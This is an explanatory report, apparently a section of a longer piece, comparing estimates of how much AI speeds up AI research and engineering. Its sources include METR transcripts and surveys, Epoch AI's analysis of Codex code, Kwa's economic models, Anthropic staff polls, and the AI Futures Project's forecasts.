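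Transcripts of work with AI are much cheaper to collect than trial results. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It calculated a time savings factor for each person:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

One AI model shortened the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results by hand, with instructions to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. The study estimated the time spent with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period once, even if the person was directing several agents.

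The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as soft upper limits on the true uplift, for several reasons.

The judging model usually estimated longer times than people did. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, and they differed by a factor of two to three on average. The model also estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while staff tend to specialise and do their own kind of work faster. When several staff members estimated their own savings, their answers were all lower than the calculated factors.

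One person reviewed eight of their own merged code changes and judged that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If such work had no value at all, a speed-up factor of 10 would fall to 5.3.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents at once may therefore save a lot of time, which a trial where developers do one task at a time would miss. But the extra tasks may be less valuable.

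The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use Claude Code, so the speed-up across all their work can be smaller. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, which makes the coding 4 times faster, and another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speed-up is a factor of 2.5.

That calculation depends on how the researcher spends time now. Suppose the researcher also spent four hours coding and four in meetings before using AI. With AI, that old day's work would take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of only 1.6. The uplift is 2.5 if all the additional code is as valuable as the code the researcher wrote before, and 1.6 if the additional code has no value. The true uplift is probably between the two, which puts the share of automation between 38% and 60%.

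### Merged code in OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It analysed 7,524 code changes that developers merged between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. It then took the middle estimate and spread those hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change.

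| Quarter | Working days analysed | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the days counted in the last column suggest that AI did part of the work, provided the estimates are about right. The first quarter's 2% comes from only two days. The rise since the second half of 2025 is based on much more data.

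These percentages do not give an average uplift, so they cannot be converted into a share of tasks. In the latest quarter, three quarters of the days still had less than 12 hours' worth of merged code. Those may include days when engineers spent most of their time reviewing code or in meetings.

The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but their estimates of how long the changes would take varied more. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

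### Kwa's derivation from Anthropic's code output

Kwa, who also wrote METR's forecasting model, showed in July 2026 how to estimate uplift without judging how long each task would take. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implied, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job.

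His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and all other work:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. (It is unrelated to the β in METR's forecasting model.) Kwa assumes that AI does not help with the other work and that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. In a Cobb-Douglas model, they then keep dividing it as before, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code output rises by a factor M, the uplift is:

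U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 2.3 with β at 0.4 and 3.5 with β at 0.6. It would fall below 2 if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding.

#### Why substitution hardly changes the uplift

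Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. To test this assumption, Kwa used a CES function, in which σ can vary. Let g be the factor by which AI raises the amount of code produced per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time optimally, the uplift is:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g directly, but it is related to M. Total code output depends on both code per hour and the hours spent coding:

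M = g × (share of time spent coding now / β)

The optimal share of time spent coding is:

β × g^(σ−1) / (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)

The denominator equals U^(σ−1). Substituting this into the equation for M gives:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the two equations determine g and U for each value of σ. The last column of the table shows the share of the old working time that AI would save, β × (1 − 1/g).

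| σ | Rise in code per hour (g) | Time spent coding now | Uplift (U) | Old working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 23.3-fold | 17% | 2.75 | 48% |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 | 44% |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 | 40% |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 | 38% |

The uplift barely changes between a σ of 0.5 and 2 because two effects nearly cancel. When code easily replaces other work, researchers move time into coding, so AI needs to speed up each hour of coding less to produce eight times as much code. But each speed-up is then worth more. For values of σ near 1, the combined effect is approximately:

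change in ln U = β(1 − β) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this, so the bracket is about 0.08 and raising σ by one would change U by only about 2%. The estimate will become more sensitive to σ if code output keeps growing. If M were 20, raising σ from 1 to 2 would raise U from 4.5 to 6.0.

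The eightfold rise also rules out very low values of σ. If coding and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, and each took half the time at first, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code. Kwa considers it unlikely that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he thinks σ is at least 0.5. Data on how contributors divide their time would narrow the range of σ further.

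The last column also shows that putting Kwa's uplift straight into f = 1 − 1/U overstates the share. An uplift of 2.83 would give a share of 65%, but the model assumes that AI helps only with coding and that coding took half the time. The rest of the uplift comes from producing more code. For values of σ between 0.5 and 2, AI saves between 40% and 48% of the old working time.

#### When AI speeds up some code more than other code

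AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, more than code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa's second model separates the two and assumes that AI's speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of its speed-up for low-stakes code. It also assumes that the two kinds of code cannot easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Total code and other work still combine through a Cobb-Douglas function.

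| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up of low-stakes code | Speed-up of high-stakes code | Uplift | Old working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 43% |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 41% |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 40% |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 40% |

The uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 because much of the additional code is the less valuable kind. Kwa excludes a low-stakes share below 30%, which would require a more than 45-fold speed-up, and a share above 90%, which would leave too little time for careful work such as code review. The results depend somewhat more on the assumed elasticity than in the first model. Varying it between 0.5 and 2 changes the uplift by up to 17%.

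#### Is eight times the code worth eight times as much?

Kwa's models count lines of code, so they overestimate the uplift if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the second model would then give an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

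Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Anthropic's code output per person reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, and he does not think the newer models were much more verbose. But he concedes that researchers may stop reading code as they produce more of it, which could let unnecessary lines accumulate.

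A second problem is that people write some code only because AI makes it quick to write. Staff at METR have used AI to make a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo an entire statistical analysis for a single check. The CES models allow for additional code being less valuable, but perhaps not by enough. If people spend their time sensibly, there is a limit to how little this code can be worth, because an hour spent producing it with AI must be worth at least as much as an hour of their normal coding. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast, that hour produces code that would take 25 hours by hand, so the code is worth at least one twenty-fifth as much per hour of manual work as their normal code.

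However, people may not spend their time sensibly. Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than helps their research. A commenter on the online version of Kwa's note described a related bottleneck in product development, where AI lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. His simplest model gives 2.83, which would rise to 3.22 if AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive.

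Others at METR disagree with his modelling or conclusions. Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measurement. If AI's code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. With β at 0.5, this gives an uplift of about 1.6, and AI saves 30% of the old working time. Rush is also more concerned about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's average covers everyone who wrote code in the preceding 12 months, so changes in that group could affect it.

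### AI's share of code and agent workdays

Companies have published newer figures on how much work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic as of November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour.

Neither figure measures uplift. If Anthropic's code output is eight times its old level and people write 10% of it, they still write 80% as much code as before. AI could therefore write 90% of the code while mostly adding to human work instead of replacing it. The 90% figure is also close to 100%, so it has little room to rise as AI improves.

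An agent's workday may produce more or less than a person's, and several agents may repeat one another's work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such counts risk measuring quantity over quality. In their example, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to obtain a mathematical result, and the agents generated text that would take a person thousands of years to read.

### METR's survey of technical workers

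Researchers can survey people about value directly, although respondents may not know the answer. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. Under f = 1 − 1/U, the median for speed implies a share of 67%, and the medians for value imply shares of 29% to 50%.

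The questions about value were:

- how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI;
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The first question is about serial uplift and the second is about parallel uplift. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people working in parallel get in each other's way, but the data did not clearly show this. It also expected the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed meaningfully. Respondents may have had a general impression of how much AI helps without being clear about which kind of uplift they were reporting.

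When asked about different dates, respondents estimated a median uplift in value of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. These correspond to shares of 23%, 50% and 60%.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

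That trial gives a rough idea of the possible error. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If the same factor applied to a reported uplift of 2, the true uplift would be about 1.4 and the share a little over a quarter. But nobody knows whether people still misjudge their gains by this much, or whether the error is the same when they are asked about value instead of speed.

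### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has reported larger gains among its own staff. In a March 2026 poll of about 130 employees, the median uplift from Claude Mythos Preview was about 4x, which would imply a share of 75%. Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each had fewer than 20 participants.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that this is a real fourfold uplift. He explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic would then have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. Employees would have to be faster at meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding.

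Greenblatt mainly objects that Anthropic did not publish the question or how long people spent answering it. Employees may have considered how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. This could produce a far higher answer, since those tasks include work they took on only because AI made it easy.

Greenblatt also finds the figure hard to reconcile with Anthropic's separate statement that doubling its overall pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. He thinks a true uplift of 40 would much more than double the pace, so the poll probably measured something looser.

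His own guess was about 1.55 for all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering, which correspond to shares of 35% and 43%. He had low confidence in both numbers but believed well-informed employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the upper end of the estimates, not the average. A 12-fold uplift would imply a share of 92%.

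METR saw these results during its assessment of Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence. As Infobae reports, employees had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) raised similar concerns about the company's survey, including its small sample and how it framed the questions.

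METR's other evidence nevertheless suggests that AI was having a large effect by October. In passages quoted by thezvi, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate suggests that he underestimated AI's effect over the year. It does not show that his estimate of 1.55 was too low for Mythos Preview in the spring. METR's figure also describes the company's pace of progress rather than a researcher's uplift, so it cannot be used as U in f = 1 − 1/U.

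METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains less favourably than employees do. Another suggestion is to ask people what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. In METR's own survey, where the choice was hypothetical, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for the month to keep AI.

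## How the estimates are compared

The estimated shares for 2026 range from 0%, for work at Anthropic that Claude does autonomously, to 92%, the share that a 12-fold productivity gain would imply. Much of this spread comes from differences in what people measured. For example, Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research and engineering in January 2026. Raj reports that, by Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February. Both figures could be correct because they describe different things.

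### Putting two estimates on the same basis

A fair comparison needs the same date, body of work, weights, threshold and unit for both estimates, and an interval for each. The model and the index differ in all of these:

| | Kwa's model | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | February and August 2026 |
| Body of work | AI research and engineering in general | Anthropic's own recorded work |
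| Weights | Hours of human labour | Probably items of recorded work |
| Threshold | People no longer spend time on the task | AI does most of the task and a person supervises |
| Unit | Share of labour that AI frees | Share of work at a given level |
| Interval | 25% to 50%, an educated guess | Depends on how often the judging model is wrong |

**Date.** Shares can change by more than ten percentage points in half a year, so comparing estimates from different dates requires adjusting one of them along an assumed trend. The date used should also be that of the models staff were using, which may not be public. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has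 not released.

Estimates need to cover the same work to be comparable. The AI Futures Project estimated that having AI in early 2026 was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which implies a share of 44% for coding alone. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, the share of all their work would be 22%. The comparison also needs a fixed mix of tasks, because companies do different work once they have AI. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless" as a measure. Comparisons with Kwa's model should use the mix of tasks from before AI, since 1/(1 − f) is how much faster people finish a given set of tasks.

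Hours of labour saved can serve as a common measure. Suppose AI saves 80% of the time on work it leads, 40% on work at "collaborates" and 10% on work at lower levels. With 1% of the work at "leads" in February, AI would have saved 11% of all hours if the rest was at the lower levels, and 40% if the rest was at "collaborates". The index's "less than 1%" is therefore compatible with much of Kwa's range.

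An uplift can describe parallel labour (more people), serial labour (faster people) or the overall pace of AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, so having 1.8 times as many engineers is worth about the same as making the existing ones 1.34 times as fast. Converting labour uplift into the pace of progress is more controversial. In an article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that AI progress would double if people worked about 5 times as fast. He thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8 times, while Anthropic's statement implies about 40.

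METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace of progress grows as a power of labour uplift, the three conversions above give an uplift of about 3.9, 5.8 or 23. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3, which would give an uplift of only 1.6, 1.9 or 3.1. METR's result alone therefore cannot show which estimate of researchers' uplift is right.

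Each conversion adds uncertainty, so an estimate that starts as a precise percentage may have a wide interval once it is converted to the same unit as the estimate it is being compared with.

### Converting Anthropic's index into an uplift

The following conversion for August 2026 is illustrative. It takes the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude led, puts another 65% at "collaborates" and 9% below that, and assumes that AI saves 80% of the time on work it leads and 10% on the work below "collaborates". If s is the saving at "collaborates", the share of hours saved is:

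f = 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.65 × s + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.217 + 0.65s

The uplift is 1/(1 − f), as before:

| Saving at "collaborates" | Share of hours saved | Uplift | Closest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 1.5 | Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for spring 2026 |
| 40% | 48% | 1.9 | METR's survey median of 2 for the value of work in March 2026 |
| 60% | 61% | 2.5 | Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 |

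Nobody has published a measurement of s, so anyone can make the index match a low, middle or high estimate by choosing a plausible value. The other two savings matter less. For example, raising the saving on work that Claude leads from 80% to 95% would add four percentage points to the share of hours saved, because that work is 26% of the total, while raising s by 15 percentage points would add almost ten.

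The weights also need care. The calculation treats 26%, 65% and 9% as shares of the time the work would take without AI. If they are shares of the hours people spend now, the formula is different:

U = h₁/(1 − s₁) + h₂/(1 − s₂) + h₃/(1 − s₃)

Here h is the share of present hours at each level, and s is the fraction of time AI saves at that level. An hour spent supervising work on which AI saves 80% of the time produces what once took five hours. If AI saves 40% at "collaborates", the uplift is then 2.5 instead of 1.9. This again assumes that all the additional work is as valuable as the old.

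The conversion can still rule out some estimates. If AI saves at most 80% of the time at the "collaborates" level and above, and at most 10% at lower levels, the uplift in August was at most 3.8 with the first set of weights and 4.7 with the second. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October would require far larger savings or a very rapid change between August and October. The reported figure may also measure something other than labour uplift, as METR's doubts about the staff polls suggest.

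### Comparing rates of change

Two estimates can give the same share in one month but imply very different trends, so Kwa also compared rates of change when he discussed his model with Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model.

He took a parallel uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which he understood to be the AI Futures Project's median. This corresponds to a share of 37.5%. He then supposed that the share had been at most 20% a year earlier, an uplift of 1.25. The logit of a share equals ln(U − 1), so the calculation is short:

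ln(0.6) − ln(0.25) = −0.511 + 1.386 = 0.876 logits a year (rounded)

This slope is a minimum, because Kwa thought the share could have been at most 20% in 2025. He used it to argue against the slowest scenarios of the AI Futures Model. If the share kept rising along this line, AI would have automated 95% of AI research when its time horizon reached 14 years of human work. The AI Futures Model's median requirement for automating all coding, which Kwa treated as about equivalent to automating 95% of AI research, was a time horizon of 125 years.

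Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He also questioned whether the share follows a logistic curve and whether Kwa's formula correctly converts it into uplift. He thought forecasts based on measurements of uplift might have somewhat narrower intervals than those based on time horizons, but probably not much narrower. He accepted that much better data in a year or two could change this.

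Lifland also corrected the starting figure, because the project's website should have given an uplift of 1.8 instead of 1.6. That alone raises the slope from 0.88 to 1.16 logits a year. Other plausible guesses change it much more:

| Share at the start of 2025 | 25% a year later | 37.5% a year later | 44% a year later | 50% a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
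| 5% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The slopes in the table, in logits per year, differ by a factor of about ten. This supports Lifland's objection, since no measurement from 2025 can distinguish a share of 5% from one of 20%. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, which implies a negative share, and the logit of a negative number is undefined.

A slope can also look different depending on whether it is measured per year or per unit of effective compute. In the slope check, Kwa treated a year as a 45-fold increase in effective compute, but in his model it initially grows 13-fold a year. A slope of 0.876 logits a year gives a 1/v of 4.3 with 45-fold growth and 2.9 with 13-fold growth. His model allows values from 1.5 to 4.2, so the first value is just outside that range and the second is near its middle. Comparing slopes per year avoids this problem as long as effective compute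 grows at a steady rate.

The slope of Anthropic's index needs converting too. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is about 7 logits a year, eight times Kwa's slope, but most of that comes from work crossing the "leads" threshold. The slope in hours saved depends on how much work was already at "collaborates" in February. With the savings of 80%, 40% and 10% used above, there are two quite different possibilities:

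- If 33% of the work was at "collaborates", as the bell-curve example for the index would imply, the share of hours saved rose from 21% to 48%. This is a slope of 2.5 logits a year.
- If 80% was at "collaborates", the share rose from 35% to 48%, a slope of 1.1 logits a year.

The second slope is close to Kwa's, while the first would mean that automation was proceeding much faster than his model assumes.

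### Comparing categories of task

Two estimates can also have the same total but differ on which work AI does. Suppose coding and experimental design each take half of researchers' hours. In one estimate, AI saves 80% of the time on coding and 10% on design. In another, it saves 50% and 40%. Both give a total of 45%, but design will soon hold research back more if the first estimate is right.

Epoch AI's list could provide common categories for comparing surveys with work records. Epoch AI suggests asking researchers how much AI helps with each task and sorting records of AI use into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next. If surveys and work records gave similar figures for each category, that would be better evidence than a matching total, because errors in different categories can cancel out in a total.

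Existing results allow a rough version of this check. In Owen's 2024 interviews, monitoring training runs seemed relatively easy to automate, while the prospects for organising distributed training were unclear. Consistent with that order, OpenAI's agents in October 2026 succeeded without help on 79% of the runs they monitored and 35% of those they launched. The interviews also put debugging among the easier tasks, yet GPT-6 failed at some debugging that experienced researchers could do in hours or days. Debugging probably includes both easy and very hard tasks.

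This check cannot test Kwa's model, which uses one curve for all research and makes no predictions for individual categories. The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately, so measurements for those two categories could show whether it predicts their order and the gap between them correctly.

Anthropic already has much of the data for a comparison by category. According to thezvi, METR's researchers could see surveys of AI uplift by team, code output for some research teams, and how much the company spent on running AI agents over time. Outsiders cannot do the full comparison because of Anthropic's redactions.

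### Predicting data that played no part in the fit

A stronger test is a backtest, which involves fitting a model to data from one past period and checking whether it predicts the next. Kwa doubted that a backtest was feasible for his model, which mainly describes the effect of automation, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

Data from earlier years are of almost no use for estimating the automation curve. If AI automates 2% of tasks, each remaining task gets 1.02 times as much human labour as without AI, compared with 1.05 times if it automates 5%. If returns to labour, α, are 0.3, this difference changes research output by less than 1%, far too little to detect in measurements of algorithmic progress. A backtest on those years could still help to estimate how hard algorithmic progress is becoming.

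Data from 2025 onwards are more useful. METR's survey respondents estimated an uplift in value of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, a rise of 1.2 logits. Another rise of that size would give an uplift of 4.3 in March 2027, or a share of 77%. The respondents predicted an uplift of 2.5, or 60%. Repeating the survey in March 2027 could show whether the straight-line projection or the respondents' forecast was closer. The March 2025 estimate is a weak starting point because respondents had to remember in 2026 how much AI had helped them a year before.

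One prediction can already be compared with a later estimate. Kwa's slope of 0.876 logits a year, starting from 37.5% in January 2026, gives a share of about 45% in the middle of the second quarter. He later estimated from Anthropic's code output that the uplift in that quarter was about 2.5. The formula f = 1 − 1/U converts this to a share of 60%, so the prediction looks far too low. But in the versions of his calculation with an uplift near 2.5, AI saved only 40% to 43% of the old working time, so by that measure the prediction looks slightly too high.

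The saving in old working time is the better comparison, because the share in Kwa's model refers to a fixed set of tasks. But the match only weakly supports the model, because Kwa's starting value was a median guess about AI companies, his later estimate covers only Anthropic, and he chose the assumptions behind both calculations.

### What would count as disagreement

Researchers should decide what would count as disagreement before they see the result. Otherwise, they could adjust the conversion until the estimates match. They could test the level against Kwa's range, which rises from 25–50% in January to 36–62% in August at 0.876 logits a year. In the illustrative conversion, Anthropic's index would fall below the August range if AI saved less than about 22% of the time at "collaborates", and above it if AI saved more than about 63%. A trial that found a saving of 10% or 75% would be evidence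 that the model's starting values, its slope or the index was wrong.

The values of 1/v in Kwa's model imply a slope of 0.6 to 1.7 logits a year when effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If researchers measured hours saved twice using the same method and found a slope of 2.5 logits a year, the model would need a steeper curve or faster growth in effective compute to match it.

Both estimates are uncertain, so a difference also has to be large compared with their combined error. If x is the logit of each estimate and e is its standard error, the test is:

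z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(e₁² + e₂²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, provided the errors are independent, which they often are not.

For the index, suppose the saving is 60% to 95% at "leads", 20% to 60% at "collaborates" and 0% to 20% below that. The share of hours saved would then be between 29% and 66%. Treating this range and Kwa's 36% to 62% as 90% intervals gives a combined standard error of about 0.58 logits. If one estimate were 50%, the other would have to be below 24% or above 76% for the difference to be significant. At present, agreement between the estimates means little, because they could differ by 20 percentage points without the difference being significant.

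### Measurements that would make the comparison informative

The most useful missing number is how much time AI saves at each level of automation. Researchers could measure this in a trial that randomly allows or forbids AI on real tasks. Raters would have to predict each task's level of automation before tasks are assigned, because a task done without AI can't be rated afterwards.

Such a trial would need many tasks. Suppose the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1, and AI truly reduces task time by 40% at "collaborates". With 100 tasks done with AI and 100 without, the 95% interval for the saving would typically run from about 21% to 55%, which is nearly the whole range in the conversion. With 400 of each, it would run from about 31% to 48%. The trial would need fewer tasks if each developer did similar tasks with and without AI.

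Researchers also need to know how many hours each kind of work takes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose software that automatically tracks how researchers divide their time, one of 14 metrics for AI's role in research and its effects. Several of the others could also help to compare top-down and bottom-up estimates:

| Metric | Use in a comparison | Main difficulty |
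|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Weights for each kind of task | Software and privacy |
| Staff surveys by type of task | Uplift by category | People misjudge their own gains |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone, and both together | Time saved with AI, and work AI can do alone | Cost, and human performance that varies between trials |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Differences in ability between categories | Most current tests cover software engineering |
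| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency in top-down models | May require training and testing more models |
| Compute spending as a share of research spending | Indirect sign that AI is replacing labour | Can rise for other reasons |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. For example, a company's compute spending could rise because chips became more expensive or because it started a larger training run. If its researchers also spent less time coding and its internal AI use rose during the same months, automation would be a more likely explanation.

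Estimating the slope requires repeated trials, which are becoming harder as developers refuse to work without AI. Researchers could instead randomly assign people an older or a newer model, one of the approaches METR suggests for estimating how fast automation rises with capability. Let R be the time a fixed set of tasks takes with the newer model, divided by the time with the older one. Then:

new share = 1 − R × (1 − old share)

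If the older model had automated 37.5% of the work and the tasks took 20% less time with the newer one, the new share would be 50%. This design still needs one good estimate of the older model's share, but nobody would have to work without AI. Comparisons with later models could also show whether the share keeps rising at the same rate on the logit scale.

Companies may be reluctant to publish figures like these. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals, and that companies could share the most sensitive ones with outside auditors. Industry totals would help test Kwa's model, which is not about any particular company. Testing Anthropic's index would require figures from Anthropic for the same months and the same work that the index covers.

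## Shared assumptions that can make estimates agree

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared three ways of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI's time horizon on coding tasks, another extrapolates coding uplift, and the third extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. He was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident in his forecast.

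Agreement between methods is informative if they could easily have disagreed. Methods that use the same inputs may agree because of those inputs, even when their shared answer is wrong.

### What the three dates have in common

Kokotajlo says that he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and that the group then calculated the results. In a footnote, he and his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, accept that a subconscious wish to confirm their existing views may still have influenced their choices. They tried to choose parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified uplift model when he set his uplift parameters.

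Kokotajlo also took his colleagues' opinions into account. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested to him that "uplift minus one" was doubling about every three and a half months. He used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

The three trends use different data, so a fault in METR's tests, for example, would not affect a company's revenue. But all three methods turn their data into a date in much the same way.

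The methods all place the Automated Coder on the same scale of capability, effective compute. The project's website instead shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the group assumed that present capability was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. An error in today's growth rate may partly cancel out, because the methods use that rate twice, first to convert a yearly trend into a distance on the scale and then to convert the distance back into years.

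An error in predicted capability growth shifts all three estimates in the same direction, so it does not cancel out. Suppose the three trends would reach the Automated Coder in 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 years if capability kept growing at today's pace. If it grew at three quarters of that pace on average, they would take 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9 years. The original estimates would agree closely, but each would be at least seven months too early. Halstead notes that the group had not updated its input series since the previous December, and that he has since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

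All three methods also use the same simulation, so they share its mistakes. An earlier version assumed that AI was not yet contributing to the present rate of progress. The group now considers this assumption increasingly false and says it would have made the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder too early. The error would probably have moved all three dates in the same direction, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

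All three methods also estimate when the same milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive, and nobody has observed it. For two of them, Kokotajlo had to guess the time horizon or revenue at which it arrives. If he imagines the milestone as easier to reach than it is, he has probably set both thresholds too low. For the uplift method, he instead set current uplift and its growth rate, and the required capability followed from the model. A reader of the post questioned whether uplift can show that the milestone is near, because even a very large speed-up for human programmers does not prove that AI can work without them.

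Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and have seen much the same evidence, but they still disagree, which is a sign that personal judgement matters. A commenter pointed out that their forecasts for a later milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had not drawn closer together. Lifland agreed that the gap had stayed about the same size and found this somewhat concerning.

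Lifland and Halstead both adjust the model's output for errors that all three methods could share. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes in the model. He did the same with its predecessor, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone when his own median was 2030. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate. Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He finds this too confident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%.

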